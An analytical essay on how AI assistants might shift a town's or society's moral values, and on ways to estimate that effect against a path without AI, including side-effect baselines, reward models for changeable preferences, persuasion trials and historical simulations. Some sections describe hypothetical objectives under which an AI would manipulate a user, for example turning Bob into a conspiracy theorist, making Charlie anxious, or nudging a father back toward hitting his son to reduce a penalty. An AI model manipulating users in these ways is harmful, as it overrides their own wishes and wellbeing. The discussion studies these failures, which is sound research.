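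Engineers who encode more progressive norms have to choose among many possible sets, and their choice will reflect their own outlook. Prevailing norms arguably have at least a sort of democratic legitimacy. Kenward and Sinclair also predict that people will resent machines that take the moral high ground, though they knew of no research that had tested this directly. A later small experiment by Teng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this prediction, because its chatbot persuaded people to judge acts more strictly. The problem of legitimacy remains, and it also affects panels, since a panel of ordinary residents will tend to defend prevailing norms, while a panel of reformers will reflect the outlook of whoever picks them.

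Kenward and Sinclair need a standard of progress to claim that machines may impede it, and they deliberately choose a modest one. They count a change in values as progress if it leads people to behave in a way that makes a catastrophe with widespread suffering much less likely, without a comparable rise in human rights violations. Other changes may be progress as well. Few people would reject this principle, so an assistant would find it hard to talk people out of it. But it doesn't settle whether the change in the town is progress, because neither the old duty nor its decline threatens a catastrophe. A fuller standard, such as Buchanan and Powell's liberalism, would settle more cases, but it would also give an assistant more opportunities to influence the people applying it.

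### Cooperative acts and cooperative people

People who agree on a standard still have to decide what to measure. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a model in which an AI makes people cooperate more for a time, while people disposed to cooperate become rarer.

In the model, people meet once, in random pairs, and each can cooperate or defect. Somebody who defects against a cooperator receives T, and the cooperator receives S. Two cooperators each receive R, and two defectors each receive P, with T > R > P > S. A share x of the population are conditional cooperators. They get an extra benefit b from mutual cooperation, large enough that they prefer to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate. The rest are selfish and always defect if they can. Nobody can see another person's type, but everyone knows the shares.

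Each person chooses an AI to act for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or not. Both AIs are free, and people can see which AI the others chose before they act. Over time, the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common, and b doesn't count towards that payoff.

Ao and Wu illustrate the model with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3. Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if their share is at least

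(P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = 1/2

Below that, they expect too many others to defect, so everyone defects. When the moral AI is available, some of them adopt it as long as their share is above

(P − S) / (R + b − S) = 1/6

The moral AI makes their cooperation credible, and other conditional cooperators who see it cooperate in return.

Suppose conditional cooperators start at 40% of the population, and 70% of them choose the moral AI at first. But selfish people can see it too, and they exploit its users. Before the AI, everyone earned 1. Now conditional cooperators earn about 1.3 on average and selfish people about 2.1, so both types gain but the selfish type spreads.

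| | Conditional cooperators | Users of the moral AI | Encounters in which both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 40% | none | none |
| Soon after it arrives | 40% | 28% | about 15% |
| In the long run | about 17% | almost none | almost none |

In this model, cooperative acts become more common soon after the AI arrives, so counting them then would suggest progress. Much later, they are about as common as before the AI, although by then far fewer people would cooperate if they trusted each other. The AI causes this by changing which type of person does well, not by persuading anyone. So even a panel that had never spoken to an AI could miss the loss if it looked only at behaviour.

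The size of the decline depends on the assumptions. If people can identify each other's AI only 80% of the time, the moral AI is less useful, so people abandon it earlier and the decline stops at about 21%. If the AI fails to bind its user 10% of the time, its users can sometimes defect, which makes it slightly more attractive, and the decline continues to about 15.5%. If people can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a moral AI, everybody may adopt one, which stops the decline. But Ao and Wu find that other outcomes remain possible, including some in which selfish people still do better.

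The model is theoretical, and some of its assumptions are strong. Real people often deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated them, and parents teach children to cooperate even when it doesn't pay. In the model, the AI is also clearly to blame, because the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40% without it. People in a real town could measure a fall from 40% to 17% and regret it, but they would have to estimate what the share would have been without the AI.

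## The path without AI as a standard

The first proposed substitute for recorded history is a comparison with the no-AI path, the course people's values would have taken without the AI system. The further a change departs from that path, the worse it scores, so an assistant that leaves a town's moral views where they would have been anyway gets a perfect score.

This standard seems to be independent of the assistant, because an assistant can't influence a world in which it never existed. Evaluators can also score the assistant without first deciding whether adult children really owe their parents a home. But "without the system" can mean different things, and under some of those meanings the standard isn't independent.

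### Three worlds without AI

Suppose that in the town where support for the duty to house ageing parents fell from 70% to 40% in ten years, support is still 40% two years later. We could compare this later figure with at least three others.

| Comparison | Support for the duty | Apparent effect of the assistant by year twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Values as they stood before AI | 70% | lowered support by 30 points |
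| AI never built | 20% | raised support by 20 points |
| AI withdrawn in year ten | 40% | none |

The 20% comes from the earlier case of young people moving away for work. The last row assumes that residents had made up their minds by year ten, so withdrawing the assistant then would have changed nothing by year twelve. Someone who regrets the loss of the old duty can therefore use the same 40% to blame the assistant for a fall of 30 points that its maker uses to claim credit for a rise of 20.

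Comparing people's current values with those they held before AI measures all the change, whatever the cause, so it counts the effects of young people moving away as the assistant's. Comparing them with the values people would hold if nobody had built the AI measures its total influence, which is what the attribution question is about. A town council deciding whether to keep the assistant needs to know what would happen if it withdrew the assistant now. But that comparison is a poor way to judge the assistant's record, because it starts from views the assistant has spent ten years influencing and so is not an independent standard.

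Withdrawing an assistant doesn't restore the world in which nobody built it, either. Residents may have stopped taking their family troubles to a priest or an aunt once they had the assistant, so withdrawing it would leave them with nobody to ask.

Even "never built" is ambiguous, because it could mean that this assistant was never built or that no AI was. If a rival company would have sold the town an assistant that gave the same advice, removing only this one makes almost no difference. Every company could say the same about its own product, although together the products may have changed the town a great deal. To find out what AI did to the town, we have to imagine the town without any of them.

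### Sushi, vases and baselines

Engineers face a similar choice when they try to stop an AI agent from doing needless damage while it carries out a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far apart they are, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase instead of through it, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

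The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this interference. An assistant scored against the values people held before AI would have a similar incentive to interfere. It would lose points whenever people changed their minds on their own, and could avoid the loss by talking them out of it.

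The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting him eat. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to its destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation and is penalized. The agent can avoid the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

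Offsetting would be worse with people. If an assistant persuades a father to stop hitting his son, and he would otherwise have continued, events depart from the no-AI path for as long as he doesn't hit the boy. An assistant trained to stay close to that path could improve its score by persuading him to start again.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized only once for each change, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. But a simple comparison would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both worlds forward, assuming that the agent does nothing more, and compare the projections.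 The effects of moral arguments need to be projected forward too, because an argument that a resident rejects today may convince her next year.

In their toy environments, the stepwise baseline avoids both interference and offsetting when combined with a suitable measure of deviation, though they don't claim to have solved the whole problem. The baseline suits an agent choosing its next action, but it is less useful for judging ten years of influence. If an assistant turned a town against a minority last year, the town's hostility is now part of the baseline, and the assistant gets no penalty for leaving it there. Adding up all the past penalties doesn't help much, because an assistant that talked a man out of his religion and then back into it would get two penalties, even though he ended up with the religion he started with.

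"Doing nothing" is ambiguous too. One earlier proposal defines inaction as never switching the system on, while Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but always takes an action with no effect. The difference hardly matters for vases, but it can matter when people ask moral questions. A mother who asks an assistant whether it is wrong to hit her son, and gets no answer, may conclude that it isn't very wrong.

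### When the AI can change what a person wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, apply the inaction baseline to people's preferences. They begin with the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in steps. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function gives the result a score. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, lets the reward function change. It has five parts:

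- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, including preferences, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

So one action can change both the world and the person. Each reward function can also score any step, including steps the person takes in a different cognitive state. This matters because people have opinions about what should happen to them after they have changed. For example, someone may want his friends to ignore him if he ever joins a cult and asks for money.

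In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores each action as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing it. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is the best according to every reward function the person could come to have. (A policy is a rule that tells the AI what to do in each situation.)

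One might add up the scores Bob would give at each step, a total called the "real-time reward". Over three steps, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at first, but he has changed by the second step, so the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximizes this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wishes.

We can't tell from the numbers whether this is wrong. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same scores, in which Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but she is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, yet any rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike.

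To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy π with an inaction policy, written π₀ here, under which the AI always does nothing. The person may still change under π₀, because of age, friends or the news. The probabilities of all the sequences of cognitive states that could follow make up the *natural reward evolution*:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

Here H is the number of steps. A policy influences the person if it gives any of these sequences a different probability. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

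This definition treats influence as all or nothing. A remark that slightly raises the chance that one resident will change her mind counts as influence, just as converting the whole town does. Krakovna and colleagues object to a similar feature in some side-effect penalties, which are as high for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Scoring a tracking system by how far it departs from the no-AI path would require a way to measure the distance between paths, such as percentage points of support, as well as a definition of departure.

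### Three objectives and a reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences may change, including one that scores everything by the person's final reward function. They find that each objective either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Three of them rely on the inaction policy.

**Natural-shifts reward** scores the AI's actions by the reward functions the person would have had without it. The AI chooses π to maximize

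E_π[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

The states and actions come from the world with the AI, but the weights on the reward functions come from the world without it. This is meant to let the person's standards develop instead of fixing them on the first day. It also removes the reward for making people easier to please. Without the AI, Bob would never have become a conspiracy theorist, so the reward function he would have as one gets no weight, and the AI doesn't try to change him.

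The method fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, where an assistant that uses the no-AI path as its standard drives a person far off that path. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he was a poet he would hate it. If the assistant does nothing, he keeps both his ambition and his ordinary life, so natural-shifts reward scores everything by the standards of the ambitious Derek. The best policy under this reward is therefore to push him into poetry and keep him there. He then scores his life at −10 per step, but the calculation leaves this score out because he wouldn't have become an unhappy poet without the AI.

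**Constrained real-time reward** forbids this. The AI maximizes the person's scores at the time, but may use only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged:

maximize E_π[Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

Under this constraint, the assistant may help Derek with his shopping but may not turn him into a poet. The constraint rules out influence by definition, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective. The constraint also protects bad changes. Suppose that, without AI, Bob's cousin would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob asks the assistant whether his cousin's claims are true, and an honest answer would save him from believing them, the constraint forbids that answer.

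**ParetoUD** permits influence if every version of the person prefers it to inaction. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that policy π can be expected to earn, as scored by someone in cognitive state θ. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of producing it. Among the policies that pass the test, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest. This requirement is meant to allow useful influence without deciding in general which influence is legitimate. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they agree with the present Taylor that staying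 undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

Such agreement may be rare. Bob in his natural state vetoes the conspiracy theories, however much his other self would enjoy them. A more persuasive AI also has to avoid more vetoes, because it could turn Bob into more kinds of people.

Agreement on an outcome can also hide an unpleasant way of reaching it. In a case that Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but aims for two. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The score he gives his own situation drops from −1 to −5, because he now worries more and still misses his target. ParetoUD still recommends frightening him, because all the possible Charlies would rather he drank two units than one.

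| | Bob | Diana | Derek | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | leave him alone | leave her alone | push him into poetry | make him anxious |
| Constrained real-time reward | leave him alone | leave her alone | leave him alone | leave him alone |
| ParetoUD | leave him alone | leave her alone | leave him alone | make him anxious |

All three objectives protect Bob, but none of them lets the AI nudge Diana.

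ParetoUD is even less promising as a test of moral progress. If an assistant could have persuaded a planter in 1780 to free his slaves, but he wanted to keep them, his present self would have vetoed the conversation. His slaves would have had no veto, because the model includes only the possible versions of the user. Requiring agreement among one person's possible selves is too strict, because his present self can block a moral improvement, and too narrow, because it leaves out other people, to whom the change often matters most.

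### Does the no-AI path deserve any authority?

Suppose a town's only radio station claims that a minority is poisoning the wells. Without AI, 60% of residents would believe the claim. Residents ask an AI assistant, which tells them there is no evidence, and only 30% believe the claim. In a second town, 30% would believe a similar claim without AI, but an assistant repeats it and the figure rises to 60%. Both assistants moved opinion by 30 points, so they are equally bad if the standard is closeness to the path without AI.

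Besides propaganda like this, the path may contain prejudice and stagnation. Carroll and colleagues concede that the natural evolution of someone's preferences may be far from perfect, and that an AI held to it as a standard can't help the person do better.

A defender can reply that the no-AI path measures influence, not goodness. Researchers in a drug trial use a placebo group to find out what the drug did, not as a model of health. This reply is right, but it abandons the original proposal, because we then need a moral standard to tell the two assistants apart.

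A more cautious defender might still give the path without AI some authority as a standard. If we can't tell good influence from bad, we might prefer an assistant that has little influence. The mistakes people make without it come from many sources, and some may cancel out, while one assistant could lead a whole country into the same mistake. This is a good reason for care where reasonable people disagree, as they do about the duty to house parents. It is a much weaker reason in the town with the radio station, where the mistake already has a single source and the facts are clear.

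Carroll and colleagues say that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice but still useful for analysing AI systems in theory. In their example, a website must show a user either news or clickbait, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. They treat news as inaction because they expect a site that ranked items by users' votes to show news by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Where inaction is especially hard to define, they advise more caution about influence. They think designers face a difficult trade-off between staying close to inaction and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

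### From one person to a society

The DR-MDP describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that it could easily be adapted to a society by having the changing reward functions represent its members' combined preferences. Someone would then have to decide how to combine those preferences. If the planter's society had counted only free men's preferences, its no-AI path would have left out those of the people with the most at stake.

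Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everybody has a personal assistant. Each person has values V, and the assistant has a picture M of those values. E is the set of values that would serve people best in present conditions. As people learn from experience, their values move towards E at rate w. The assistant updates M at rate λ and pulls its user's values towards M with strength α. Because M is always a little out of date, this pull slows people's movement towards E.

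If E moves at a constant speed v, a user ends up behind it by a distance of

v · (α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind. A "free user", for whom α = 0, is 20 steps behind. So the assistant accounts for half of the delay, and the other half would occur without it. Tomašev and colleagues use the free user to measure the assistant's influence, but they measure goodness by scoring everybody against E.

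However, it assumes that E is the right place to go. Tomašev and colleagues admit that conditions can shift in a harmful direction, for example towards weaker protection of human rights, and that their model doesn't distinguish this from healthy change. In that case, an assistant that keeps people attached to their old values might protect those people, and the extra 20 steps of delay would be a benefit.

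E can also lose its independence. In an extension of the model, institutions adapt to what people think, so E moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ, as well as moving for outside reasons at a speed v. The whole society then settles at a speed of

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

Suppose κ is 0.05 and the other settings stay the same. The society then moves at half of v without the assistants' influence and at a third of v with it. People hold on to older values and institutions follow the people, so there is less for anyone to adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

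Somebody who measured only the distance between people's values and E would underestimate the problem. The assistants double that distance when E moves independently, but in this example they increase it by only a third because they also slow E down. The whole society is moving a third more slowly than the society in which α is zero, and only comparing the two shows this.

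## Estimating the path without AI

Nobody can run a real town again without its assistant, so researchers have to estimate the no-AI path from evidence they can collect.

### What trials measure

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who uses an AI system and who doesn't. With enough people, the two groups start out much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the system.

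The first trials of this kind used models that are now old. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that it is or that it isn't. Afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. The survey took place in the same session, so the study didn't measure how long the new opinions lasted.

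Costello and colleagues (2024) had people discuss conspiracy theories briefly with ChatGPT, and belief in the theories fell by 20% on average. Two months later, that drop had not changed significantly, according to a summary in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026).

In a much larger set of experiments, most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 6,923 people to talk with AI systems or with human persuaders, some of them champion debaters. In three of the four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing and rated it again. In the first two, AI moved ratings about 14 points further than a neutral conversation did, and elite debaters moved them about 8 points further. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people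 gave new ratings. Among them, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to tell from zero. Unlike the main experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

Whether a remainder of 1.9 points matters depends on whether the effect adds up over repeated conversations. If each conversation added another 1.9 points, ten would move someone by 19, but if later ones only renewed the effect of the first, ten would still leave 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research, and it matters a great deal for an assistant that people consult every week.

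The control group also talked to an AI, but about a neutral topic. This isolates the effect of persuasion, but it doesn't show what people would have done without AI. In the third experiment, professional canvassers moved ratings by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more. So the effect of AI is nearly 13 points if the person would otherwise have had a neutral chat, but only about 6 if a canvasser would have made the same case.

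### Trials on moral judgements

Trials on moral judgements are smaller. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, programmed one chatbot to reason from moral rules, such as never intentionally killing, and another to reason from total welfare. In their second study, 274 Americans judged 20 dilemmas, either alone or after discussing each one with a chatbot. Compared with working alone, using the rule-based chatbot increased people's tendency to judge by rules by 0.77 standard deviations, and using the welfare-based chatbot increased their tendency to judge by consequences by 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who used the rule-based chatbot relied on rules more than about 78% of those who worked alone.

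Participants gave these answers right after discussing the same dilemmas, so some may simply have taken the chatbot's advice. Lyu and colleagues' other study retested its 124 participants two weeks later. It had no group without AI, but the two chatbots' users could be compared with each other. The gap between them in rule-based judgement had narrowed by two fifths, from 0.90 standard deviations to 0.53, and the gap in consequence-based judgement by a quarter, from 0.98 to 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay" in their abstract, which understates the loss.

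Landes and colleagues chose more ordinary problems. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. In a study of 490 people, participants moved their answers by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale after reading a chatbot's advice. It made no difference whether the chatbot had earlier given them sensible advice or told them to buy potted plants and dance. But nobody answered twice without advice, so some of the movement may be the usual variation when people answer the same moral question again.

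Even a lasting effect may be narrow. Teng and colleagues also asked how severely people wanted to punish the acts they had discussed. The persuasive chatbot changed these answers too, but that effect had disappeared overall after two weeks, while its effect on ratings of immorality had lasted.

In most of these trials, the researchers gave the AI a side to argue. The trials are good evidence of how much a system can influence someone in a short time. An ordinary assistant may push its users less hard but continue to influence them for years.

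### Control groups have neighbours

This kind of trial assumes that people without the assistant are unaffected by those who have it. Statisticians call it interference, or spillover, when one person's treatment changes another's outcome. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares the problem to a cramped block of flats full of heavy smokers. If one tenant quits, her lungs benefit only a little because she still breathes everyone else's smoke, but that doesn't mean smoking in the building does little harm.

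Felton is replying to critics who cite small effects from trials in which teenagers or adults give up social media. He distinguishes the effect of changing one person's use from the effect of changing everybody's. Adapted to the town, with Y standing for a resident's support for the duty to house ageing parents, the two effects are:

- local effect = Y(she uses the assistant, others use it) − Y(she doesn't, others do)
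- global effect = Y(she uses the assistant, others use it) − Y(she doesn't, and nor do others)

Researchers average each difference over all residents. The attribution question is about the global effect, but a trial on individuals in a town where most people use the AI system measures something close to the local effect.

Suppose that, without the assistant, 55% of residents would support the duty. The assistant's arguments lower support by 15 points among those who hear them, whether from the assistant or from a neighbour. Among non-users, 80% hear the arguments second-hand if everybody else uses the assistant, and 40% do if half the town uses it.

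| Residents who use the assistant | Support among users | Support among non-users | Difference a trial would find | Fall across the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 54.9% | 14.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Half | 40% | 49% | 9 points | 10.5 points |
| All but a few | 40% | 43% | 3 points | about 15 points |

The measured effect shrinks from nearly 15 points to 3, while the effect on the town grows from almost nothing to 15. The company that makes the assistant could therefore run an honest trial in the tenth year and report that the assistant hardly changes anyone's mind.

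Second-hand arguments are only one way the assistant can influence people who don't use it. Felton also describes how moods and habits spread among friends, how people who stay off a platform become isolated, and how institutions adapt to what most people do. A daughter in the town who never uses the assistant still reads a local paper whose editor drafts with it, and has a council that its users helped elect. If the council stops building houses with a room for grandparents, she may give up the duty because she has no room for her mother.

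Spillover can make an effect look smaller or larger. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which describes an experiment on a video platform, argues that any spillover there would shrink the measured difference, because part of the change would reach the control group. But people can also react against a moral view. If non-users are so shocked by lonely parents next door that 58% of them support the duty instead of 55%, a trial would find a difference of 18 points instead of 15 and exaggerate the assistant's effect.

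The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people influence each other. It also warns about control subjects who use AI without permission and models that change during a study. Felton thinks trials of whole groups, such as schools, could be invaluable for studying widespread access to generative AI. To study the assistant, researchers would randomly choose which towns get it and which wait. This would capture arguments between neighbours but miss changes in national law or television, which reach every town. A company is also unlikely to leave its model unchanged for the ten years the study would take.

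### Towns that adopt late

Without a trial, researchers can compare a town that adopted the assistant early with one that adopted it late for its own reasons. Suppose support for the duty falls from 70% to 40% in the early town, and from 74% to 59% over the same ten years in the late town, which hasn't yet adopted the assistant. Support falls by 30 points in the first town and 15 in the second, so the assistant's estimated effect is a 15-point fall.

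This method, known as difference-in-differences, allows the towns to start at different levels, but it assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Researchers can check whether the towns changed in parallel in earlier decades. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though the towns could still have diverged later even without the assistant.

Communities that refuse a technology are often poor comparisons, because their reasons for refusing may also affect their morals. Suppose a devout town distrusts machines and holds on to the old duty, so its support for the duty falls by only 5 points. Support in the early town fell by 30 points, but 20 of those would have been lost without the assistant because young people were leaving for work. Comparing the two towns would attribute 25 points of the early town's fall to the assistant, when it caused 10.

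A delay unrelated to the residents' outlook is much better. A company may launch in one language before another, or a regulator may block a system, as Italy's did with ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. But a month is too short for a country's morals to change much.

Subtracting one town's change from the other's also removes any effect the assistant had on both towns. If opinion in the early towns leads parliament to pay for care homes everywhere, and this lowers support by 5 points in both towns, the comparison still gives 15 points, even though the assistant's full effect on the early town was 20.

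The comparison also measures the assistant's effect only until the late town adopts it. After that, any remaining difference between the towns shows the effect of a ten-year head start. If the late town catches up, the difference disappears even though the assistant has permanently changed both towns.

### Carrying the old trend forward

If every town adopts the assistant at once, researchers can still project the trend from before it arrived. They need to use only data from that period, since later data include the assistant's influence. The projection shows where views would have gone if nothing had interrupted the earlier trend.

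But moral trends often speed up or level off. Suppose surveys taken ten years apart, before the assistant was introduced, found support for the duty at 86%, 80% and 70%. One reasonable forecast is that support keeps falling by 10 points a decade, the most recent rate. Another is that the drop keeps growing by 4 points each decade, to 14, 18 and then 22 points.

| Years after the assistant arrives | Steady fall | Accelerating fall | Disagreement |
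|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| 20 | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| 30 | 40% | 16% | 24 points |

If actual support is 40% after ten years, both forecasts suggest that the assistant lowered it, by 20 points under one and 16 under the other. If support is still 40% after thirty years, the first forecast implies that the assistant had no effect, and the second implies that it raised support by 24 points. We can't tell from the three old surveys which forecast is right.

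Other causes may also begin at about the same time, and the argument over social media shows how hard it is to separate them. Many researchers date the decline in American teenagers' mental health from 2012, but Felton notes that the rise in teenage suicide began around 2008, and that economic troubles may have contributed to the wider decline. A trend line fitted up to 2007 would therefore give a different baseline from one fitted up to 2011. Choosing a year is just as awkward for AI, because recommendation algorithms were selecting people's news long before chatbots became popular. A trend that ends in 2022 may therefore exclude the effects of chatbots but still include those of earlier AI.

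### Simulating people who never met the system

Researchers might instead simulate people and leave the AI out. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this for recommenders, the systems that choose what users see online. They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender showed users and what the users picked. The network learns to estimate each user's preferences and how these change. It can then simulate a user's future under a different recommender by predicting her next choice, adding the prediction to her history and repeating the process.

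To approximate having no recommender, they simulate one that shows items at random. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts" and measure how far a real recommender's effects depart from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ(actual) − xₜ · uₜ(natural)]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, and u is a list of numbers describing her preferences, so x · u is the value she places on the item. Suppose a recommender has given a user a taste for conspiracy videos. She values the latest one she picked at 9 but would have valued it at 2 after random recommendations, so it adds 7 to the distance.

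Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The network predicted changes in preference almost as well as a method given the true rules. With real users, nobody can observe the preferences to check the predictions. The network also has to learn from people whom earlier recommenders have already influenced, and it needs an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The random baseline doesn't suit an assistant either, because a world where assistants gave random answers about hitting children would not resemble a world without assistants.

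Language models trained only on old text could answer moral questions in addition to predicting clicks. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Further training a modern model on old text is not enough either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) reports that models adjusted in this way produced writing that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic period writing. ProgressGym's models may have the same problem, since they started from Llama 3. Talkie's developers also avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages, because these can insert present-day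 facts into old documents.

One way to check for such leaks is to test whether a model predicts later text less well. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this in bits per byte, where a lower figure means better prediction. Talkie's figure is 1.14 for text written before its cut-off and 1.61 for text written after. This suggests that the later world is unfamiliar to the model, but not that the model has the morals of 1930. *Chronologic* (2026) points out that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them, and that it may lose differences between people in training.

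For the no-AI path, the model's cut-off would have to fall shortly before chatbots spread, perhaps at the end of 2021. The model would then represent people of that time, but not how their views would have changed afterwards. To simulate those changes, researchers would have to tell the simulated people about later wars, prices and elections. But AI has helped to write later news and may have influenced some of the events. Leaving out the news to avoid AI's influence would also leave out everything else that might have changed people's minds.

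### Checking the simulation

Researchers can test a simulation of this kind on a period before AI. For example, they could train a model on text from before 1950, simulate the next ten years and compare the results with opinion polls from 1960. They would need to choose the method before looking at the polls, and test it on several moral questions, including some on which opinion hardly changed, because a method that always predicted change would look accurate if they tested it only on famous cases of change.

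If it passed, they could apply the same method to people of 2021. For the first few years, they could also compare the simulated people with the control groups in trials and with people who still rarely used AI. These checks become weaker as the cut-off date recedes, because more people will have used AI and those who haven't will be more unusual. Old people can describe what they believed in 2021, but what they have heard since may change how they remember it, and eventually they will all have died.

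There is also less history to test a longer simulation on. The years from 1940 to 2021 contain eight separate ten-year periods, two of thirty years and only one of fifty. Predicting six of the eight short periods well would be some evidence that a method works, but one success over fifty years could be luck. Using earlier centuries would add periods, but the evidence is weaker. There were no modern opinion polls in 1850, so researchers would have to compare one reconstruction from texts with another.

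### How far an estimate can reach

Researchers can estimate the short-run effect of a particular system on individuals. With a good trial, they could estimate how much a month of conversations with the assistant lowers residents' average support for the duty, give a margin of error, and check how much of the effect remains a year later. The result would apply to that version of the assistant and to people like those in the trial.

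The effect on a town over several years is harder to estimate, but a rough estimate is still possible. Felton recommends combining kinds of evidence that have different faults. Suppose a late trial shows a 3-point fall in support, a comparison with other towns shows a 15-point fall, and the old trend suggests 16 to 20. The trial probably understates the effect because non-users hear the same arguments, while the estimate from the trend may include the effects of a recession. It would be reasonable to conclude that the assistant lowered support, probably by well over 3 points, but not that it lowered support by exactly 15.

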